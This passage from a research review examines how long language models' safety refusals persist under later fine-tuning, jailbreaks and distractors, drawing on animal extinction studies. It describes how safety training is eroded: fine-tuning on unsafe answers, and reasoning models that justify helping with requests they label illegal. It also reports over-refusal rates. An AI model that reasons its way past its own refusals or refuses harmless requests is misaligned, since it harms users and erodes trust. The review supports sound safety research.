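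They also found that rebound grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and with the amount of pretraining text. But in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) found that among models with 3 to 32 billion weights, the larger ones kept more of their safety when later trained on math problems. The first study used unsafe answers instead, so size may protect refusals against training on math but not against training on unsafe answers.

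Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained two models to be safe for varying numbers of steps, then trained them on unsafe answers. The length of the safety training made little difference, and safety fell rapidly back to its starting level in every case.

This agrees with the results from the small networks without replay, which ordinary fine-tuning also lacks. Ji and colleagues' finding is harder to explain, because neither version of the counting model predicts that extra training would hurt.

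### An equation for the loss of safety

Huang and colleagues derived an equation for how supervised fine-tuning changes the share of a model's answers that are safe. The full version sums over every token and uses a matrix to represent how training on one piece of text affects predictions for another. Without those interactions, it has this form at a single token:

change in S ∝ S(1 − S) × [(1 − S)C₋ − S·C₊ + D]

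S is the probability of a safe answer. C₊ measures how concentrated the safe answers are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, given that the answer will be safe. It equals 1 if every safe answer continues the same way and 0.1 if ten continuations are equally likely. C₋ is the same measure for unsafe answers. D is the driving force, which is positive when the new training data resembles the model's safe answers more than its unsafe ones. The other two terms in the brackets make up the rebound force.

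Suppose a model answers safely 90 percent of the time, its unsafe answers vary widely, and the new training is unrelated to safety, so C₋ and D are both close to zero. If the model always refuses in the same words, the bracket is about −0.9. If its refusals are split evenly among ten continuations, the bracket is about −0.09, so safety starts to fall only a tenth as fast.

The factor S(1 − S) is the same as p(1 − p) in the one-logit account. With only one way to refuse and one way to comply, the equation reduces to that account's rule for fine-tuning, apart from a factor of two. With more possible answers, C₊ becomes a second quantity that affects persistence, as mass does in momentum theory. But C₊ depends on the variety of a model's refusals, and the equation has no term for how often those refusals earned reward.

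To test this, Huang and colleagues wrote four versions of a safety dataset, ranging from one fixed refusal to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower versions lost safety faster, even when compared at matched levels of safety. This also happened when the later training used ordinary instructions instead of unsafe answers. The researchers could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so the results fit the equation but do not confirm its details.

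Their most intriguing result is that models with longer safety training relearned it faster after it was undone. They undid the training until the models scored about the same as before any of it, then showed them the safety data again. The first training had left something in the weights that the models' behavior did not reveal. But behavioral mass is supposed to slow the loss of a behavior, and what remained in the weights only sped up its return.

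### Stock refusals and explained refusals

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, also studied how the wording of refusals affects their persistence. A model learned a stock refusal in around 100 training steps, about as long as it took to learn to answer every harmful request with a fixed, unrelated sentence. They suspected that a response so loosely tied to the request would also be easy to overwrite.

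They trained three base models on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, then on another 10,000 harmless ones. The answers to the harmful requests were either stock refusals or explanations of why that particular request was harmful. The table adds two measures of persistence to their results.

| Model and type of refusal | Answers not rated harmful, before later training | After | Proportion of baseline | Loss in logits |
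|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, stock | 50.7% | 25.2% | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, explained | 71.2% | 41.3% | 0.58 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B, stock | 76.1% | 13.5% | 0.18 | 3.0 |
| Mistral-7B, explained | 89.5% | 29.9% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, stock | 58.1% | 20.2% | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, explained | 64.9% | 39.4% | 0.61 | 1.0 |

Explained refusals left every model safer at the end, but the results are weaker evidence about persistence because the models with explained refusals also started out safer. On the logit scale, only Llama clearly lost less safety during the later training. For Qwen and Mistral, most of the final advantage was there before that training began.

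Zhang and colleagues also measured how improbable the safe answers were under the original model. Within each setting, more improbable answers were associated with a greater loss of safety (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67), but the correlation across all settings was only 0.28. Naturalness of wording therefore explains only part of why some refusals last longer.

### Harmless lessons that weaken refusals

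Much of the erosion developers face is accidental. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared models before and after training to reason about math or code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 percent of plainly harmful requests, and the reasoning versions did so for 60 to 95 percent. One family of models was trained on only about 1,000 reasoning examples.

The models could still recognize harmful requests. The researchers asked some of them to classify the same requests, and these models labeled 95 to 99 percent unsafe. In many cases, a model wrote in its reasoning that a request was illegal and then gave a justification for helping, such as assuming that the user was a security professional. The training data contained none of the phrases that often accompanied this behavior. When the researchers included just 50 examples of safety reasoning in the training,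 one model refused more than 95 percent of harmful requests.

The later training contained no harmful requests to refuse, so none of this is extinction. Internal measurements of one model suggest that learning to reason made it more compliant in general. Only a few safety examples were needed, which also fits the importance of replay in the small networks, although the examples were probably not copies of the models' original safety data.

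Whether later training wears refusals away may depend on the type of training. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report that reinforcement learning on math and code, with automatically checked answers, preserved or improved safety, while supervised training often eroded it. They also prove that safety stays constant if success at the rewarded task is independent of safety across the model's possible ways of answering.

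Their proof treats each request separately, so in it rewards for math cannot affect a refusal. Real networks share weights across requests, and two of the models that Yong and Bach tested had become far less safe after reinforcement learning alone. The two studies tested different reinforcement-trained models and scored harm differently, so their disagreement is unresolved. Cho and colleagues also used early stopping, which limits how far a model can drift.

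### Refusals learned by imitation and by reinforcement

The method used to teach refusals might also affect how long they last. The best evidence involves preference training, in which a model learns to favor the better of two answers. Preference training is closer to reinforcement than plain imitation is, but the model usually receives no reward for its own answers.

Zhang and colleagues gave preference training to three instruction-following models, then trained them further on harmless instructions. Harmful answers rose from 0.06 to 75.4 percent for Mistral and from 7.6 to 48.5 percent for Vicuna. Mistral started with almost perfect refusals but ended up much less safe than Vicuna. Momentum theory would lead us to expect that a high refusal rate is a poor guide to persistence, but the two models differed in far too many ways for this result to support the theory's explanation.

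Mistral's final rate of harmful answers after preference training falls between the 70 and 86 percent that Zhang and colleagues found after the two kinds of imitation training. The comparison is loose because the preference experiments used different starting models and safety data.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) made a better-controlled comparison, training each of three models by plain imitation, by imitation with written reasoning, and by preferences. The method changed how the models computed refusals internally, and reasoning had a distinctive effect in all three models. No method produced refusals that were both spread across many components and easy to correct, with little loss of general ability. The paper did not test whether the refusals would survive later training, so the differences it found suggest unequal durability but do not establish it.

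Within reinforcement learning, the objective can matter even when the rewards are the same. Sabbaghi and colleagues modified GRPO to prepare a model for later changes. Their method maximizes the lowest average reward among all the models that a limited amount of further training could produce. This is roughly equivalent to maximizing:

average reward − √(2ρ × variance of reward)

Here ρ is the amount of change the method allows for. Models trained this way lost substantially less safety under later fine-tuning than models trained with ordinary GRPO.

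The frequency of reward did not create this persistence, but the refusal rate may still affect it. If a refusal earns 1 and compliance earns 0, the reward's variance is p(1 − p), where p is the refusal rate, so the penalty mainly adds pressure to eliminate the last few failures. With ρ at 0.1, raising the refusal rate from 99 to 99.9 percent improves the ordinary objective by 0.009 and the modified one by 0.039. Some of the benefit could come from refusal rates slightly closer to 100 percent. Rewards with more than two levels would leave more room for an effect separate from the refusal rate.

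### Reward rate, total training or neither

No experiment here varied how often refusals earned reward while keeping the amount of training equal, so there is no direct evidence on whether more frequent reward makes refusals more resistant to later training. The evidence that more total training makes them more resistant is weak in language models. The effect appears in an agent that keeps counts and in small networks that keep training on their old data. In larger models that did not keep training on old data, additional safety training either made no difference or made refusals wear away faster.

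Persistence can still vary separately from the refusal rate. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one of which was trained on text rich in safety material near the end of pretraining. After identical supervised fine-tuning, that version refused slightly less overall than the other, at 79.6 percent. After identical preference training, its refusal rate fell to 69.1 percent but was now higher than the other version's. The advantage was small, about 2.3 percentage points when the experiment was repeated with a different source of preferences, and it also appeared after reinforcement learning on math. Nevin saw the same kind of crossover in pigeons, but here the difference came from the pretraining text, with no reward for refusing.

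Further training does not always weaken a trained behavior. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) measured how firmly models stuck to certain decisions when an operator's instructions legitimately overrode those decisions. Fine-tuning sometimes made the models more resistant to such instructions, depending on the subject and the direction of the training.

On present evidence, neither reward rate nor total training explains how long refusals last. The evidence is stronger for the variety of the refusals, the text used to train a model before safety training, and the presence of safety examples in later training.

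The proposed experiment with three contexts could still find an effect of reward rate. Its later training includes none of the earlier episodes, so rehearsal could not protect the refusals in any context. But the researchers should also compare how varied the refusals are in each context. If more frequent reward made refusals more uniform, Huang and colleagues' equation predicts they would fade faster, which could hide any mass the reward had built.

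## Training schedules that might make refusals harder to disrupt

Momentum theory seems to imply that developers should reward refusals as often as possible in the contexts where they matter most. But a well-known finding in learning psychology is that behavior often persists longer during extinction if only some responses were previously rewarded.

### Rewarding every refusal or only some

The partial reinforcement extinction effect is the tendency of behavior to persist longer after rewards stop if it was previously rewarded only some of the time. A dog that has always received a scrap for begging can tell within a meal or two that the scraps have stopped, while a dog that received one for every tenth attempt could keep begging through several meals before the change became obvious. *Avian Emotions*, an article on fear and frustration in birds, reports that the effect occurs in many species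 and under a wide range of conditions.

Animals' behavior fades faster after constant reward than after intermittent reward. This is hard to explain with momentum theory because rewarding every response gives an animal more reinforcers per hour, which should build more mass and slow extinction. Animals also respond more to a signal for constant reward than to one for intermittent reward, so their preference doesn't match their persistence, although the theory treats both as measures of the same mass.

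Nevin and Grace answered that extinction applies two forces at once. It breaks the link between the response and its reward, and it changes the animal's surroundings, because the food was part of the setting in which the animal learned. Either change can reduce responding by itself. Animals respond less when food keeps coming but no longer depends on what they do. They also respond less, at least for a while, when their surroundings change but food stays available. After constant reward the surroundings change more, because more food disappears. Nevin and Grace's equation for extinction is:

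log(Bx/Bo) = −x(c + dr)/r^a

This is the resurgence equation without alternative reward and with an adjustable exponent, a. The number of extinction sessions is x, the reinforcer rate during training is r, and the resulting behavioral mass is r^a. The disruptive force is the sum of c, from breaking the link between response and reinforcer, and dr, from the change in surroundings.

Nevin and Grace set c at 1 and fitted the equation to the 1990 experiment in which pigeons earned extra food on another key. The best-fitting values were 0.35 for a and 0.001 for d, and the table shows what the equation predicts with them.

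| Reinforcers per hour in training | Mass | Force per session | Pecking after three sessions of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 7% of baseline |
| 60 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 17% |
| 500 | 8.8 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 4,000 | 18.2 | 5.0 | 15% |

Mass keeps growing with the reinforcer rate, but above roughly 500 reinforcers an hour, the force grows faster than the mass. In Nevin's laboratory, pigeons rewarded for every peck sometimes earned more than 4,000 reinforcers an hour, not counting the time they spent eating. By this equation, their pecking should fade slightly faster than that of birds earning 60 an hour.

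The evidence for this explanation is thin. Nevin and Grace estimated four quantities from nine slopes, and the experiment included only two total reinforcer rates, 15 and 60 an hour, so the turning point lies far outside the data. They also noted that d should shrink during extinction, and that the equation cannot produce the brief burst of extra responding that often follows the loss of reward. The turning point also does not explain why rats in the 1998 experiment kept pressing longer after the leaner schedule when the two schedules alternated from day to day. According to Craig, those schedules provided only about 30 and 120 reinforcers an hour. *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013) describes the evidence for the effect itself as mixed, and notes a negative effect of partial reward even where it yielded more on average.

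Intermittent reward would also help only against extinction. Some researchers have recommended it to therapists so that a client's progress outlasts the rewards given in the clinic. Nevin and Grace objected that everyday life has many other disruptors, such as distraction and competing habits, and that resistance to those rises steadily with the rate of reward. Jailbreaks and long inputs don't withdraw reward either, so the theory still predicts that refusals will resist them better if they are rewarded often.

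No experiment seems to have compared constant with intermittent reward for refusals. The nearest result comes from a much simpler learner, a simulated agent that uses the time since its last reward to work out which situation it is in. According to *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, this agent shows the partial reinforcement extinction effect. A language model in ordinary training lacks this information because reward changes its weights but doesn't appear in its input. Its input therefore stays the same when the reward stops, so Nevin and Grace's explanation gives no reason to expect the effect in language models unless something in that input, such as the system prompt, changes along with the reward.

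The drawback of intermittent reward, slower learning, is easier to predict. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* describes slower learning under partial reinforcement as well established in animals. The toy model with a single logit also learns more slowly when rewards are intermittent. If only 15 percent of refusals earn a reward, the model takes almost seven times as long to reach any given refusal rate as it does when all of them do.

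In GRPO, intermittent reward might even make refusals more fragile. If chance decides which refusals in a group earn a reward, training favors the wording of those that do. These effects cancel out on average, but random reward combined with clipping made one model's answers more predictable, and Huang and colleagues found that uniform refusals fade faster than varied ones. Nobody has tested whether rewarding refusals at random weakens them in this way.

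### How many safety examples to use

Under momentum theory, extra safety training stops helping once refusals are stable. It should keep helping if the learner counts its experiences. On the coverage view, extra examples help only if they cover new kinds of situations.

A model needs few examples to start refusing well. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training sets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples. About 1,000 were enough for strong safety, and reasoning ability stayed stable at every size. Fewer can be enough if they are carefully chosen, as in the repair that used 700 examples to stop refusals from collapsing just before the answer.

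Keeping those refusals through later training may take far more safety examples. *LoX* (2025) trained models on different numbers of safety examples and then on grade-school math. Attacks afterward succeeded 33 percent of the time against the model trained on the fewest examples (22,500) and 15 percent of the time against the model trained on the most (65,600).

The same experiment suggests a possible mechanism. The researchers identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights and measured how much of the total safety change lay along them. The math training reduced that share in every model, and models that kept more of it lost less safety.

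This is better evidence for the value of more safety training than the studies that later trained models on unsafe answers provide. In those studies, Huang and colleagues found little benefit from longer safety training, and Ji and colleagues found that it made safety disappear faster. Extra safety examples may protect refusals against accidental erosion but not against deliberate removal. The models in *LoX* may also simply have been safer before the math training, since the attack success rate measured afterward is not a proportion of baseline.

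A larger dataset usually also means more training steps. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared safety methods on between 100 and 63,094 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, keeping each method's training recipe fixed as the data grew. The researchers note that their results therefore describe practical scaling and don't isolate the effect of data. Repeated runs typically differed by only about half a percentage point in attack success. If noise was similar in *LoX*, an 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

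Adding more safety examples doesn't make up for poorly chosen content. *Refuse without Refusal* tested safety datasets of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 examples. At every size, models trained only on explanations of why a request was harmful wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than models whose training answers included a standard refusal statement.

### Early, late or throughout

Safety training usually begins after pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, moved part of it earlier. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, adding safety material from the start, after 20 percent of the tokens, after 60 percent, or never. The material included harmful web pages, rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refused. For some models, they also inserted a special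 marker in harmful text. Until they added the safety material, they trained the models only on text rated safe.

Models that saw only safe text were the least safe straight after pretraining. Under ordinary text generation, the safest models were those that began seeing safety material after 20 or 60 percent of the tokens, both before and after a standard course of chat and safety training. The researchers then trained the models on math problems to test whether the safety gains would last, but the paper reports this result inconsistently. The best starting point was 20 to 60 percent according to the abstract but 0 or 20 percent according to the caption for the relevant results, so the two agree only on 20 percent.

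An earlier start also means more safety material, so the comparison mixes timing with amount. Amount alone doesn't explain the results, because starting at the beginning was not always best. Models that started at 20 or 60 percent also resisted computer-optimized attack strings better than those that started at the beginning or never. But starting at the beginning worked best with a decoding method that discards continuations likely to lead to the marker for harmful text.

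The models with firmer refusals were no less helpful. The earlier the safety material entered training, the more often the models complied with harmless requests. Average scores on general tests were 37.2 percent with safety material from the start and between 35.6 and 36.7 percent otherwise. The main drawback is that a developer has to rewrite part of an enormous collection of text and can't apply the method to a model that has already finished pretraining.

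For an existing model, the cheaper option is to include safety examples in any later training. *LSSF* (2026), citing earlier experiments, reports that adding safe data to later fine-tuning raises the minimum level of safety and reduces drift. This fits results from small networks, which kept their good behavior only when they continued to train on old data, and from reasoning models, one of which needed just 50 safety examples. Developers can't rely on this method once customers or attackers control the later training.

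Research on pigeons suggests that a recent period of richer reinforcement reliably makes behavior more persistent only if it lasts more than two sessions. Craig trained birds with two key colors and repeatedly swapped which one provided about 120 reinforcers an hour and which provided about 30. By the end, both colors had provided the same amount of food, but one had been richer during the final stretch. When Craig swapped the schedules every 20, 5 or 3 sessions, pecking was more persistent in extinction under the color that had been richer most recently. When he swapped them every session or every two sessions, neither color had a consistent advantage.

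Persistence took longer to change than pecking rate, which the birds usually adjusted within one session of a swap. Earlier conditions can also affect persistence after they end. In a 2005 experiment that Craig describes, Doughty and colleagues gave pigeons 90 sessions in which only one of two contexts provided food, then made both provide it equally. Pecking in the context that had provided no food was still slightly less persistent after five sessions, but not after ten.

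If refusals behaved like pecking, a developer should finish training with a steady period of frequent reward for refusing. A last stage devoted entirely to other skills would make refusals less persistent, even if the refusal rate hardly changed. Seeing this effect wouldn't distinguish momentum theory from the choice account, which also gives recent rewards more weight. Nobody knows how many training steps correspond to three sessions with a pigeon.

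Craig also found that pecking under one color faded faster in extinction if he had first withdrawn food under the other color. By analogy, if a training stage stopped rewarding some behavior under one system prompt, refusals under another prompt might become easier to extinguish.

### Correcting a habit before it sets

Reinforcement learning can also give a model bad habits, and a developer has to decide when to correct them. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) studied a model that learned to answer questions about videos without using the order of events. This habit is a shortcut rather than a refusal, so the study applies to refusals only by analogy.

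Xu shuffled the frames of each video and measured how often the model's answer stayed the same. During training with ordinary reward, that share rose from about 0.77 to 0.91, mostly between steps 16 and 24. Xu then trained saved copies of the model from before, during and after the rise for 50 more steps each, with a penalty for correct answers that did not depend on frame order.

| Penalty begins | Share of answers unchanged by shuffling |
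|---|---|
| Before the shortcut forms | Down to 0.60 by the end |
| While it forms | Down to between 0.74 and 0.78 |
| After it has formed | Between 0.78 and 0.88 throughout |

The copies' different starting points explain only part of the difference, since the early correction lowered the share by about 0.17 and the late one by at most 0.13. The late correction could have had a smaller effect without anything like behavioral mass, because once almost every answer relies on the shortcut, few groups of answers include an alternative to favor.

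Another of Xu's results complicates the case for early correction. When the same penalty applied from the first step, the shortcut's share still rose to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67. The penalty therefore didn't always prevent the shortcut, but with enough further training it could reverse one that had already formed. Doubling the penalty lowered the final share to 0.48, but accuracy was 55 percent, compared with 82 percent without any penalty. Some of the lost correct answers had probably been guesses. Each timing condition had only one run, on one model.

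For refusals, the analogous advice would be to correct a model's tendency to comply with harmful requests while it still refuses often enough for those refusals to be rewarded in training.

### Rewarding other good behavior in the same context

Giving pigeons extra food for pecking another key made them peck the target key less often but more persistently. Tota-Faucette (1991), as described by Nevin and Grace, found a similar gain in persistence among children learning to relax their muscles. The children earned points exchangeable for toys by relaxing in two signaled situations, and in one of them they also received free points or toys. They relaxed about equally well in both situations during training, but when all the rewards stopped, relaxation lasted much longer in the situation that had included free rewards.

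Extra reward can also make unwanted behavior more persistent. Mace (1991) worked with a child who stole food. Rewarding the child for eating properly made the thefts much rarer. But when someone physically blocked the thefts, the child kept trying to steal for far longer than before the rewards began. The equivalent in a model would be the occasional harmful compliance that survives refusal training.

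Instead of rewarding only refusals, training could also reward a language model for safe partial answers. A model asked how to pick a particular lock might explain how such locks work but decline to explain how to pick it. Momentum theory and the choice account both predict that this training would make plain refusals less frequent, but only momentum theory predicts that it would also make them harder to disrupt. A test would have to count harmful answers as well as refusals, because a model that shifts from refusing to giving safe partial answers has not become less safe.

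*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* gives some indirect evidence. Without harmless examples in the training data, attacks succeeded only 1.3 to 2.0 percent of the time, but over-refusal was as high as 54.7 percent. Adding harmless examples greatly reduced over-refusal but raised attack success to between 4.0 and 7.3 percent. Teaching other good behavior thus made the models more useful and slightly less safe, which is the direction the choice account predicts. But the models learned by imitation, and no one measured how well their refusals persisted relative to a baseline.

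The content of the alternative response may matter more than how often training rewards it. For example, *Teaching Claude Why* found that training on reasons generalized better than training on examples of good behavior alone.

### Practicing under attack

On the coverage view, models should be trained on the disruptors themselves, and a momentum theorist could agree if practice reduces a disruptor's force. Experiments on models support this option better than any other, but it can take a lot of resources.

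*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained two models, with 8 billion and 3 billion weights, on harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks.

| Measure | Larger model, before | After | Smaller model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 11.5% | 2.1–3.1% | 20.1% | 0.9–1.1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks | 20–22% | 74–84% | 14–22% | 90–94% |
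| Refusals of plain harmless requests | 4.5% | 32–36% | 5.1% | 44–55% |

Converting these rates to logits shows that the models learned little about telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In the larger model, training shifted answers to real jailbreaks about 1.6 logits toward safety and answers to harmless lookalikes about 2.6 logits toward refusal. In the smaller model, the shifts were about 3.2 and 4.0. The comparison is rough because the requests came from different test sets. Still, both models seem to have learned mainly to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, along with many requests that don't.

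Developers can also train a model to decline amid distractions. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions from a set of documents and to decline when the documents lacked the answer. The training included distractors, which were documents that looked relevant but were not. The questions were harmless and the model declined because it lacked evidence, so this was not safety refusal, but a developer might try similar training with harmful requests.

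One version of the model earned reward mainly for correct answers, and declining counted as correct when the evidence was missing. A second version also earned a reward when its written reasoning was more relevant to the question than any single document. The table averages results over four sets of questions.

| Measure | Before training | Trained without relevance reward | Trained with relevance reward |
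|---|---|---|---|
| Declined correctly when evidence was missing | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Answered correctly, no distractors | 43.1% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
| Answered correctly, distractors added | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |
| Declined wrongly, no distractors | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Declined wrongly, distractors added | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |

With the relevance reward, the model's accuracy under distraction was 98 percent of its accuracy without distractors, compared with 93 percent before training. Answering therefore became more resistant to this disruptor. The results can't show the same for declining, because every test with missing evidence used distractors in place of the relevant documents. The improvement on those tests could come from a greater readiness to decline any question, and the rise in wrong refusals suggests that at least part of it did. On questions that needed several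 unstated steps of reasoning, even the better version declined 86 percent of the time when distractors were present, despite having the evidence it needed.

Comparing the two trained versions also gives a loose test of the effect of rewarding another behavior in the same context. Rewarding relevant reasoning reduced both correct and incorrect refusals, as the choice account would predict. The comparison doesn't test momentum theory's further claim that the remaining refusals should be harder to disrupt.

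### Firmness without refusing everything

Over-refusal is the most common side effect of firm refusals. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tried to reduce it by changing what a model is rewarded for while it reasons. They first gave four open reasoning models 1,000 harmful prompts. The models rarely considered a harmful line of thought, and when one did, its final answer tended to be harmful too. Kim and Kumar concluded that the reasoning was often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. Such a model has no good way to work out whether a request that sounds dangerous is innocent.

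Their method trains a 1.5-billion-weight model with two opposing rewards. On harmful prompts, the model earns reward for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning, up to a limit, and separately for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it earns reward for being helpful. They hope that a model that has followed a harmful interpretation and come back from it will better recognize when no harmful interpretation applies.

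Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response. The model soon learned to give safe answers, but its reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and it became less helpful. They then updated the model only on responses whose answers were not yet fully safe, but the reasoning became less harmful than they wanted. Training became stable only when they applied one reward to the reasoning and the other to the answer. The proposed experiment on refusals and arithmetic also depends on keeping rewards separate, and this result shows that doing so can work within a single response.

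Kim and Kumar scored each model by taking the quadratic mean of the share of attacks it withstood and the share of ambiguous but harmless requests it answered, so a perfect model would score 1. Their model scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 when the combined reward applied to the whole response and 0.892 when only the final answer earned reward. An earlier model with 7 billion weights scored 0.909. A quadratic mean slightly favors lopsided results, but the effect is too small to explain the lead.

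They also tested a disruptor that targets the reasoning directly. Another model wrote the first few sentences of harmful reasoning, and the model under test had to continue from there.

| Training | Answer safety, first set of harmful prompts | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Competing rewards, applied separately | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Competing rewards, applied to the whole response | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.869 | 0.769 |
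| Qwen3-1.7B, an open model for comparison | 0.610 | 0.677 |

The advantage over the other trained versions is modest but in the expected direction, since the model had practiced recovering from its own harmful reasoning. Coverage explains the advantage more easily than reward frequency does. One drawback of the method is that the reasoning can contain harmful plans, which a developer would have to keep from users. Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four training runs to get a stable model, though they did the same for the versions they trained for comparison.

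### The options ranked

The table ranks the options by how well experiments on models support them as ways to make refusals harder to disrupt. The ranking excludes evidence from animal research.

| Option | Evidence in models | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Practice under attack | Strong for attacks like those in training; large effects in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* | Severe over-refusal when the training includes only harmful requests |
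| Safety examples mixed into later training | Fairly strong; small networks, reasoning models and *LSSF* agree | Works only if the developer controls the later training |
| Separate rewards for reasoning and answer | Moderate; one study with good comparisons, by Kim and Kumar | Harmful content in the reasoning; complex training |
| Safety material during pretraining | Moderate; one study at one model size, by Sam and colleagues, with timing and amount mixed | Requires pretraining a new model |
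| More safety examples | Mixed; helped against math training in *LoX*, but not against training on unsafe answers | More data and training time |
| Early correction of bad habits | Weak; one study of shortcuts, by Xu | A strong penalty can reduce accuracy |
| Reward for other good behavior | Indirect; less over-refusal but slightly weaker safety, with persistence unmeasured | May also strengthen harmful compliance |
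| Frequent reward for refusing late in training | None; pigeons only | Unknown |
| Intermittent reward | None for refusals; one simulated agent shows the extinction effect | Slower learning |
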